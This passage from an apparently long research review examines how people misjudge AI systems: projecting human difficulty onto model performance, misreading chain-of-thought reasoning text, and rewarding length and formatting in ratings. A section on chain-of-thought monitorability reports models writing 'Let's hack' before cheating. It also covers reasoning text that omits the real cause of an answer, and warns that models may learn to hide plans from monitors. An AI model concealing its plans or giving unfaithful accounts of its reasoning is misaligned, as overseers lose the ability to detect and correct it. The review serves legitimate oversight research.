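| Easy items only | 66% success | 66% | 14% | Stop using the AI |
| Hard items only | 66% success | 96% | 66% | Use it for everything |
| Everything | 66% success on both types | 90% | 42% | Carry on |
| Nothing | No results | Whatever the manager already believed | Whatever the manager already believed | Carry on without it, if pessimistic |

The best policy is to use the AI only for hard items, but the manager can't settle on it. The manager takes success on hard items as a sign of high ability, expects the AI to do even better on easy ones, and so assigns it those too. The AI then does much worse on easy items than the manager forecast. The manager still keeps using it for everything, because no other single level of ability fits the results better and the forecasts still favour the AI over humans on both types. A manager who has given up on the AI doesn't return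 to it, because they see no results that could change their mind.

A real manager might notice the gap between 90% and 66% and abandon the model. Even with Morgan, more than half of the participants chose the best policy, which nobody who projects fully would be expected to do. The theory therefore describes a trap that only some people fall into. Auditors could fall into it because they choose their own tests. An auditor who skips the basic checks because a system passed a hard examination will collect no evidence against the assumption that it would pass those checks too.

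### When a better model does worse

People also generalise from one subject to another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles.

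For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's estimates for the other. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see mathematics and physics as related abilities, but not mathematics and literature. The changes that did occur followed a pattern. After training on the judgements, BERT, a small language model from 2018, could tell 81% of the time whether a pair had changed people's estimates.

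People's predictions about what an AI can do may follow a regular pattern and still be wrong. In one example, people saw the model Llama-2 work out which position a football player held after several swaps. They became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues show that such errors can make a better model do worse in practice. Suppose that model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model B answers every question on arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. B is at least as good as A on every question. After trying A, a user gives it only arithmetic questions, which it always gets right. After trying B, the user concludes that it can do mathematics in general and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, so it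 gets a third of them wrong.

To look for this pattern in real systems, Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models on how well people's expectations matched their answers. GPT-4 came first when misplaced trust and misplaced doubt counted equally. It came last when the scoring suited a user who relies on a model only if at least 99% sure the answer is correct, with 0.379 against 0.392 for the much smaller Alpaca. GPT-4's last place is tentative because the gap is small, the scores rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the human expectations are BERT's estimates. The calculus argument holds even if that ranking is wrong, and *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) extends it to productivity, arguing that a model that is very good on average can be hard to use well if people cannot tell where it is reliable.

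People's predictions of AI choices show a similar pattern. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's.

### Does AI success follow human difficulty more closely now?

ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4 are now old. If newer models fail mainly where people fail, projecting human abilities onto AI will have become more accurate, even if people's assumptions haven't changed.

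On some tasks, how hard people find a problem is a good guide to how hard AI will find it. Van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, tested models on Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word, and had three people attempt each puzzle. GPT-4o, from November 2024, solved 32% of the puzzles that none of the three people solved and 78% of those that all three did. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, solved 73% and 95%. For each model, the odds of success were between seven and eight times as high on the puzzles everyone solved as on those no one solved. By that measure, human difficulty predicts the newer model's failures about as well as it predicted the older one's.

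Research on longer tasks also finds that AI does worse on tasks that are harder for humans. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes the standard curve for AI agents, on which success declines as the time humans need for a task increases. *BRIDGE* (2026) does the reverse, estimating human completion times from AI models' results. For text-based tasks from the labour market, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) puts AI success at 67% for very short tasks, 57% for median-length tasks and 44% for very long ones. This decline is gentle, and we would not expect a human worker who failed a third of the shortest tasks to complete nearly half of the longest.

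Human judgement of difficulty can even be more informative than a model's own. When models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments in *SciPredict* (2026), experts' difficulty ratings separated the questions models got right from those they got wrong better than the models' own ratings did.

On other tasks, the link between human difficulty and model performance is weak. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) compared models' answers to medical examination items with the items' difficulty for human candidates. Even for the most informative models, the correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 would mean the same ranking, and the largest models did not always match human difficulty most closely. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of −0.52 between human-rated difficulty and the accuracy of 35 models on 2,000 mathematics questions. In the word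 puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found "loll" and "illicit", but models missed them 98% of the time.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models have more human-like patterns of difficulty. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that larger models were closer to humans in how they ranked sentence structures by difficulty. But *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites research in which smaller models sometimes matched human test-takers better. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested questions about what one character thinks another character thinks. GPT-6 Sol scored 92% on the simplest questions but 33% on those with four layers of belief. People also did very badly on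 the most deeply nested questions, though they could not reread the stories.

ChatGPT 3.5 therefore looks unusual in that its performance was completely unrelated to human difficulty. Human difficulty usually helps predict where a current model will do worse on average, but it is a much poorer guide to whether the model will get a particular item right. Someone who labels single answers needs to predict individual items, so projection should mislead them more than it misleads someone who forecasts average scores.

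It is harder to say whether people's predictions have improved. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 US adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The researchers expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

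This result counts against a strong version of projection, but several details weaken that evidence. Easy errors did lower participants' ratings of how well AI performs in general. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Bids were also an insensitive measure. A bidder who took the error rates at face value and ignored risk would have bid 20 cents less after five errors than after one, but participants bid only about 6 cents less. Participants also had to write their own prompts, so their bids may partly reflect doubts about their own prompting.

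The participants in Anthis and colleagues' experiment could also see a clear pattern in the ten diagrams, whereas those in the ChatGPT prediction study saw a single result. People may project less when they can see where a tool fails. The experiment did not test whether participants' expectations were accurate, so it does not show whether people now predict AI performance better than they did in 2023.

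### Is projection a reasonable default?

A person who knows almost nothing about an AI system needs some starting assumption. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* calls treating AI like a person a coping strategy that may often work surprisingly well. Dreyfuss and Raux write that relying on human performance "could be entirely rational" for a typical user. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid the wrong assumption but would learn more slowly, and might put off using a helpful tool.

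Their mathematics shows when the default makes sense. Suppose that a person's best initial guess at AI difficulty is human difficulty, and that the person then gets a noisy impression of the true value. The right weight on human difficulty is

λ = N / (N + D)

where N is the variance of the noise and D is how widely the person expects AI difficulty to vary around human difficulty. If N is three times D, then λ is 0.75, and heavy projection is the correct response to ignorance. The weight should shrink as evidence accumulates and N falls. It should also be smaller for anyone who has reason to think that AI and human difficulty differ widely.

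This justifies projection as a starting point but not the Morgan result, because a name, a logo and a typing effect reveal almost nothing about which mathematics items an AI will fail. If participants had projected only as much as their ignorance justified, the presentation should have made little difference. Researchers may do the same. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a language model's responses resemble human ones, researchers can come to expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would.

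Evaluators also should not write a model off for failing an easy question, or simply assume that the failure was a quirk. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may fail a test because of the prompt's format or the way software splits text into units, much as a child may fail because the wording is confusing. An evaluator can often find out whether the failure was a quirk by rewording the question and trying again.

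Evaluators also need a default assumption less than ordinary users do, because they can often run more tests. An auditor with an answer key and a few hundred items that vary in difficulty for humans can measure how closely a system's failures follow that difficulty. On the TIMSS items, this check would have shown that ChatGPT 3.5 could solve hard problems and still fail easy ones.

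## What do people misread in an AI's written reasoning?

Many models now write step-by-step reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. It reads like a person thinking aloud, with remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait, is that right?", so people may project human habits onto it, as they do onto test results. If a pupil writes "16 glasses make 8 pairs" and then "8 × 8 = 64", a teacher assumes that the second line depends on the first. An evaluator who reads a model's text the same way assumes that a later step depends on the earlier steps that seem to justify it.

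### The AI narrative test

In an experiment called the AI narrative test, 80 people, nearly all with a university degree, tried to work out which sentences in a reasoning text had influenced later ones. Two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote the texts while solving grade-school word problems from GSM8K, a standard collection.

The researchers used deletion to define dependence between sentences without relying on anyone's reading of the text. They cut the text off just before a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model generate the target sentence again. They switched off the randomness in the model's output so that only the deletion could change the result. Another language model then rated how similar the new sentence was to the original, from 1 (completely different) to 10 (the same in meaning). If the two differed greatly, the researchers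 counted the deleted sentence as crucial to the target.

Each of the 50 questions had four earlier sentences to choose from, exactly one of which was crucial. The instructions explained the deletion test, and participants could also see how the target sentence would begin if the crucial sentence were missing.

In one question, Kylar wants 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of the price. The model works out that a discounted glass costs $3, a pair costs $8 and eight pairs cost $64. The next sentence, "Wait, is that right?", is the target. The crucial sentence was the first one, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model skipped the check and went straight to the total. Participants most often chose the calculation of the $3 price, which is a sensible guess because a person who stops to double-check usually has a calculation in mind.

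Participants got 29% of the questions right on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best score was 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and neither did frequent AI users or people who had seen reasoning texts before. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and taking longer did not help.

On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same answer. That answer was right on 10 of these 25 questions, or 40% (the researchers report 42% in their summary). This is weak evidence that they did better than chance, since guessing would get at least 10 right about 7% of the time. Here too, readers often agreed on a wrong answer.

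The average also hides a large difference between the models. Participants got 38% right on texts from DeepSeek-R1 but only 21% on texts from Qwen3-32B, which is below the rate for guessing. If that shortfall is real, readers of the Qwen texts found the wrong sentences more convincing than the right ones.

### What deleting a sentence measures

The glasses question also shows a weakness in the deletion test. "Okay, let's see" isn't a reason for anything, so the test must be detecting influences on tone and phrasing as well as on reasoning.

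Switching off the randomness probably makes this worse. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of continuing with "Wait" and a 49% chance of continuing with "Therefore". Without randomness, it always writes "Wait". If deleting a filler phrase lowers the chance of "Wait" to 49%, the model always writes "Therefore", and the filler looks crucial. Deleting a real premise might cut the chance of "Wait" from 95% to 55%, but the model would still write "Wait", so the test would register no change.

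Deletion can also miss real support. In another problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Participants most often chose the sentence giving the "four times" rule. The multiplication needs that rule, but the text states it twice, so the model could still use one mention when the other was deleted. Deletion instead identified "Seattle has 20 sheep" as the crucial sentence, although the text also gives that number twice. Readers probably could not have known which repetition mattered.

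Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, add that removing a step from a model's written reasoning may leave a text unlike anything the model would write by itself. The model might then write a different next sentence because the text is strange, rather than because the missing step mattered.

The narrative test is therefore good evidence that people cannot predict the effect of a deletion. It is weaker evidence that they misjudge which steps an answer depends on, particularly because the problems were so easy that the models may have needed almost no written reasoning to solve them.

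Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured importance without deleting anything. They stopped a text after each step, had the model finish it 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change that it makes to this rate:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the chance of reaching the original answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is the chance after adding step a. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote, in much the same words, that it might have made an error in setting up the problem. The first time, the chance didn't change, but the second time the model found a wrong sign and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

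Steps that clearly changed the chance by more than ten percentage points were rare, making up about 2% of all steps for one small model. Solutions to the easy GSM8K problems were less likely to contain such a step than solutions to competition problems, which supports the objection that grade-school arithmetic is a poor place to look for dependence.

Du and colleagues then checked whether a reader could pick out the important steps from the words alone. Their readers were language models, not people. On the main test set, the best model without special training scored nine times below the limit set by noise in the measurements. Training brought such readers to roughly half of that limit for solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but to only 10–20% of it for correct ones. (A step with no measured importance can still be logically necessary, if the model was certain to write something equivalent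 anyway.)

People in the narrative test may have done badly partly because the text didn't contain enough information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, identify the important steps better than the text does.

*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning text holds what the model needs for its next computation and is not a log of the computations it has already done. Similarly, a chess position contains nearly everything the players need to continue, but many different games could have led to it, so someone who infers the history from the board will often be wrong.

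### Text that leaves out the real cause

Written reasoning is faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its answer. Barez and colleagues give four conditions for this: the steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on them and not on some unstated factor, no critical cause may be missing, and the steps should be valid reasoning. They apply the last condition less strictly, because a model can reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately.

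Models often fail to meet these conditions. In experiments that Barez and colleagues review, researchers added a suggested answer to the prompt. Models usually adopted it and wrote a justification, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of nearby numbers. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the carrying method taught in school.

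These models are old, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint experiments can exaggerate the problem. But Du and colleagues found a related effect with a different method. They gave a small model 100 stories about moral conflicts and asked whether the narrator was in the wrong. Without a hint in the prompt, 58% of the model's reasoning texts contained at least one step that clearly shifted the verdict. With a hint, only 15% did, so most of the reasoning came after the verdict was settled.

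Many researchers treat reasoning text as a record of how a model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the text being faithful. The share was 40% among medical papers, though that is only 14 of 35.

A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning before it is sound. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used computer-generated word problems, for which the quantities each step should use are known exactly. They trained small models, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, only on correct reasoning for problems of up to 15 operations. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the models' correct answers came with invalid reasoning. On problems with 23 operations, more than in any training problem, 31.6% did.

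More than half of those invalid texts contained no arithmetic mistakes or undefined names. For example, suppose the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of salivary glands in a manatee are both 21. A model that needs the number of glands can use the number of manatees by mistake and still get the right total. An evaluator who checks only the arithmetic will miss the error, because finding it requires comparing the step with the original problem.

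Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on reasoning texts after scrambling the first 30% of the sentences into unreadable strings. These models solved 75% of 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for models that wrote no reasoning. Reasoning text can therefore help a model even when no person could follow it. The experiments did not measure faithfulness, and results from such small models may not apply to leading ones.

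### What readers can still do with the text

Most evaluators don't need to trace every dependency. They may only want to find a mistake, decide whether to accept an answer, or notice that a model is planning something it shouldn't.

People can be good at finding mistakes in an AI's written reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people recruited in university classes short solutions by GPT-5, some with one planted error. When the solution was plain step-by-step text, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the correct solutions. But when they had to say which step introduced an important supporting fact, their agreement was close to chance (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). So people can spot a false step even when they disagree about how the steps fit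 together. The solutions averaged only about four steps, and each participant checked just one plain text for errors, so the two percentages together rest on at most 50 judgements.

Deciding whether to accept an answer is harder when one can't check it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Each group had about 25 people, who earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

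| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Reasoning text | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants who read the reasoning text accepted more of the correct answers and no more of the wrong ones. This is a modest improvement, but the text did not help them catch errors. These figures do not quite support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could be chance.

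Participants also rated whether each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said it did for 57% of the reasoning texts but for 83% of the one-sided arguments. A different model had written those arguments after the fact, so they had played no part in producing the answer. When participants found a reasoning text helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, although only 56% of their judgements were right. The feeling of having followed a model's reasoning is evidently a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

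The strongest argument for reading a model's reasoning text is that it may reveal the model's intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a harmful plan might show up there. First, any long enough chain of reasoning has to go through the text. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they produce, and a result from the last layers can get back to the first ones only if the model writes it down. Second, models tend to think out loud even when they don't have to. Some have written things like "Let's hack" before cheating on a task.

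An evaluator who finds such a sentence doesn't need a faithful account of the whole computation. Barez and colleagues accept this use. They recommend keeping reasoning text for communication and monitoring, but checking it by other means before treating it as an explanation. The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) takes a similar position, and measures whether a reader can follow the text and whether it covers the reasoning the reader would need.

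The absence of a suspicious sentence in a model's reasoning is much weaker evidence than the presence of one. If a model cheats in 10% of its runs and states its plan in 60% of those, then by Bayes' rule, finding no stated plan lowers the chance that it cheated from 10% to about 4%. If it states its plan in only 10% of the runs where it cheats, the chance falls only to about 9%. An evaluator who assumes that a model writes down everything it is doing would put the chance at zero in both cases.

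The more favourable figure may not last. Korbak and colleagues warn that models may stop writing readable reasoning if developers train them mainly on results, and may learn to hide their plans if developers reward reasoning that looks harmless. Some harmful actions may not need much reasoning at all. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent models can do more without writing anything down, which casts doubt on the whole approach of monitoring written reasoning. It also reports that training can make the text more informative, though it is unclear how well the gains survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring.

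The same paper distinguishes three ways in which monitoring can fail: the text leaves out relevant information, the information is hard to understand, or it is clear and the reader still draws the wrong conclusion. A hint that a model never mentions is missing information, and better reading won't recover it. The results on step importance suggest that missing information also contributed to readers' wrong conclusions in the narrative test. Teaching evaluators that reasoning text isn't a diary could stop them from reading too much into it, but they still wouldn't know what the model left out.

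## Which noticeable features pull ratings away from quality?

Evaluators are supposed to judge whether an answer is true and complete, but checking this takes time and knowledge. Salience bias often leads them to judge instead by features they can see at a glance, such as the answer's length and how confident it sounds. They can notice these even when they can't tell whether a claim is true.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes such judgements using the lens model from psychology. In this model, a judge can't observe a quality such as informativeness directly, so they infer it from cues in the answer. The inference is only as reliable as the link between the cue and the quality, and that link may differ between human writers and language models.

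Suppose that when people write answers, 70% of the careful ones are long and 40% of the careless ones are. An evaluator who starts at 50:50 and sees a long answer should put the chance that it is careful at 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.40) ≈ 64%. Now suppose a language model writes long answers 80% of the time, whether or not it has the facts right. Length is then no evidence of accuracy, so the evaluator should stay at 50%.

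An evaluator who still says 64% is applying the structural assumption that a careful answer is a long one to a case where it fails. The assumption gives the evaluator a reason to rely on length, and because length is so easy to see, the evaluator may not look for anything else.

### Confident wording and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early test of this kind of substitution in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had two groups of crowdworkers judge 900 texts, most of them by language models. One group scored each text overall from one to five, using whatever criteria they thought important. The other marked which of ten types of error each text contained, such as refusing a reasonable request or getting a fact wrong.

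Refusals lowered the overall scores most. Factual errors, which take more work to spot than refusals, lowered them much less. Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked the errors again, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

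| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found the most there. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the differences between their own three figures could be due to chance. They also knew what they were testing. But the gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is too wide for chance to explain.

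A preference for confident prose can't explain the gap either, because these crowdworkers had to say whether the answer was factually wrong. They had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. However, they earned £0.60 per pair of answers, which at the median rate of just over £13 an hour left under three minutes to check both for seven kinds of error.

Evaluators' general impression of an answer also affected their judgement of its facts. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Complex language made no significant difference to how many factual errors they reported.

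### Longer explanations raise confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested length more directly. They asked 179 people in the United States how likely a language model was to have answered a question correctly. The model's answer to each question stayed the same, but the accompanying text varied. Some participants saw a statement of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Others saw an explanation, either short (a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on which of the three models was used) or long (a median of 64 to 115 words).

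The researchers assigned the lengths, so a long explanation was no more likely than a short one to come with a correct answer. Participants were still more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, where guessing would pick the right answer 50% of the time, they would have more confidence in the right one about 57% of the time with bare statements and 54% with long explanations.

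People were also more confident in an answer when its wording was surer, whether or not that certainty was justified. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements where the wording roughly matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, people's confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely. Participants went wrong by assuming that the model used phrases like "I am sure" only when they were justified, as a careful speaker would.

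The experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. Their age matters less here than in studies of what models can do, because the experiment measured how people respond to wording. But participants always saw the model's answer before judging it, and seeing the answer first can sway people by itself.

### What wins votes on public leaderboards

On some public leaderboards, called arenas, visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. The votes show which features are more common in winning answers, but not why.

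In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues searched seven preference datasets for such features without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers and had a language model describe each difference. They estimated how each difference affected an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

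On LMArena, a large public arena, answers with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 percentage points higher. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower. The effect of a confident tone depended on the setting. Definitive answers did 8 points better on Reddit, but definitive opinions did 8 points worse in PRISM, a dataset with many conversations about values and controversial topics.

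Movva and colleagues tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics. The remaining questions mostly may have no factually wrong answer, so people who preferred certain formatting in these data did not necessarily overlook errors.

Arenas now try to remove the effect of style from their rankings. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), Arena.ai's leaderboard has done so by default since May 2025, adjusting for length, headers, list items and bold text. The method adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

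log-odds that A wins = [r(A) − r(B)] + γ × [s(A) − s(B)]

Here r is a model's rating, s measures a stylistic feature of its answer, and γ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which is odds of 1.5, and A's extra bold text is associated with 19% higher odds of winning. Dividing 1.5 by 1.19 gives odds of 1.26, so the adjusted ratings predict that A would win 56% of votes if both models used bold text equally.

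The 19% comes from *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analysed about 137,000 French votes on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. An answer's odds of winning were 19% higher for each additional standard deviation of bold text, after adjusting for other formatting and for which models wrote the answers. Adjusting for length and language as well reduced the increase to 11%, which would turn an even contest into roughly 53 to 47. Varied vocabulary, which readers can't see at a glance, went with 17% higher odds, so noticeable features are not the only ones that predict votes.

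Even modest effects like these can greatly change a leaderboard. When Zilinskas and colleagues switched on Compar:IA's style adjustment in July 2026, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 fell from 2nd to 28th. The adjusted ranking may not be a better guide to which models are more capable. When the researchers compared their own rankings with seven capability tests, adjusting for formatting slightly reduced the agreement with all seven, though each difference could be chance and the broadest test didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium.

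A good model may also organise its answers well, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality along with any bias. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that votes alone can't separate quality from bias. Separating them would take an experiment that varies an answer's presentation and keeps its content the same.

### Do people simply like the style?

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to the one Zilinskas and colleagues call for. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. People then compared 100 pairs of versions for each feature, with three judgements per pair.

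On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12), whereas reward models trained on human choices tended to score them higher (+0.36). The reward models also strongly favoured lists, but there their choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of pairs, so people must usually have favoured lists too.

Since the content was nearly the same, raters seem to have preferred the lists themselves, perhaps with good reason. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which headings and similar signals helped people learn, on average.

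The finding about the other features is less certain because the rewrites exaggerated them. One jargon-filled version said that exercise "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". A reader could reject that and still be impressed by a few well-placed technical terms. People may also dislike a padded answer but trust it more, so this experiment doesn't contradict the finding that long explanations raise confidence.

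A preference for length can also be reasonable. Chen and colleagues analysed ratings by 1,396 people in PRISM, where the median answer was only 57 words long. At that length, a longer answer may well contain more useful information. On Compar:IA, where answers are much longer, being one standard deviation longer was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among the shorter answers, but only 6% higher odds among the longer ones. We would expect this if people cared about length only until an answer had enough information, though some bias is still possible.

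Before rating any answers, PRISM participants said how much they cared about attributes such as factuality and safety. The survey didn't cover length, formatting or refusals, yet these features correlated with ratings at least as strongly as simple text measures of the attributes it did cover. That could be a sign of bias, but it could also mean that simple text measures capture attributes like factuality poorly.

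Chen and colleagues have better evidence, from written feedback, that some people really do like longer answers. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. If everyone favoured length only because it catches the eye, there would be no obvious reason for their ratings to match their requests.

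### Preferences that change or form on the spot

Some ratings may not reflect a settled preference. Wu's participants missed 91% of the secret swaps between their chosen and rejected answers, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiment, people choosing between faces missed 87%.

Of Wu's 50 participants, 39 missed all four swaps. One had chosen an answer that explained how people came to associate the planet Venus with the Devil. The answer swapped in for it said Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Other participants gave reasons that matched their original choice, so they had kept some memory of what they preferred. The answers in each pair also seem to have been hard to tell apart, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. People might notice more swaps if one answer were plainly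 better.

Choice blindness makes it harder to find out why evaluators favour long answers. An evaluator who defends length as a sign of careful work may really believe that, or may have invented the reason when asked. Wu describes an older experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position. Instead, they described differences that did not exist. Asking evaluators to defend a preference is therefore a weak test of whether they hold a structural assumption.

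Repeating an item tests more directly whether a preference is stable. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person in PRISM who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In a dataset about harm, they looked at 281 cases where one person had rated two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. The two ratings differed by more than 15 points out of 100 in 29% of them.

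Raters may have had good reasons for some of those differences. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request worded in terms of maximising power output. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a preference that depends on wording, but the rater may have thought the second request was ordinary engineering.

Noticeable features influence ratings more when evaluators' preferences are unstable, because people without a settled view have to form one from whatever stands out. Random changes of mind alone would not favour long or heavily formatted answers, because they would push ratings in both directions.

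Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the evaluators rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. This helps explain why removing the most inconsistent evaluators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. On a scale that stops at 100, someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering by consistency could favour severe raters over accurate ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether filtering this way would improve a reward model.

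### Evaluators who understand the question differently

Raters can also disagree because they interpret the same criterion differently. An evaluator who takes "helpful" to mean "thorough" will consistently prefer longer answers, while one who takes it to mean "easy to act on" may prefer a short list. Consistency checks don't detect such differences, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking evaluators what they think the criterion means, or comparing how different groups use it.

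The word "toxic" poses the same problem. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, give the example of one player telling another "you are awful at this". A gaming company might count that as toxic, but it would not be hate speech, because it does not target a protected group.

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), the full study behind that article, tested what happens when an annotator's own definition of toxic content differs from the official one. The annotators were nine language models, not people. The researchers asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how closely its explanation matched a dataset's official definition. Models whose explanations matched more closely also labelled more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after accounting for differences between datasets).

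Official definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors, and errors made with high confidence were especially hard to correct. When the researchers gave the models a definition from the wrong dataset, the models changed their labels to match it but remained just as confident.

These results resemble the classroom studies in which students fitted new facts into an old idea, but they are not evidence about human evaluators. A person can ask what "toxic" is supposed to cover, or notice that a guideline makes no sense. The study suggests an easy check worth trying with people, which is to have them define the criterion in their own words before they label anything.

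### Which results tell the explanations apart?

Each explanation predicts something that the others do not.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Changing only the presentation changes what people believe is true | Steyvers and colleagues: longer explanations raised confidence but did not help people tell right from wrong |
| Real liking | People reward a style that they have asked for | Chen and colleagues: people who wanted shorter answers gave length less weight |
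| Unstable preferences | The same person rates the same item differently on another occasion | Ghafouri and colleagues: one reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 |
| Different readings of the question | Each person is consistent, and their definitions predict their labels | Casanova and colleagues: models' own definitions predicted their accuracy, but the study did not test people |

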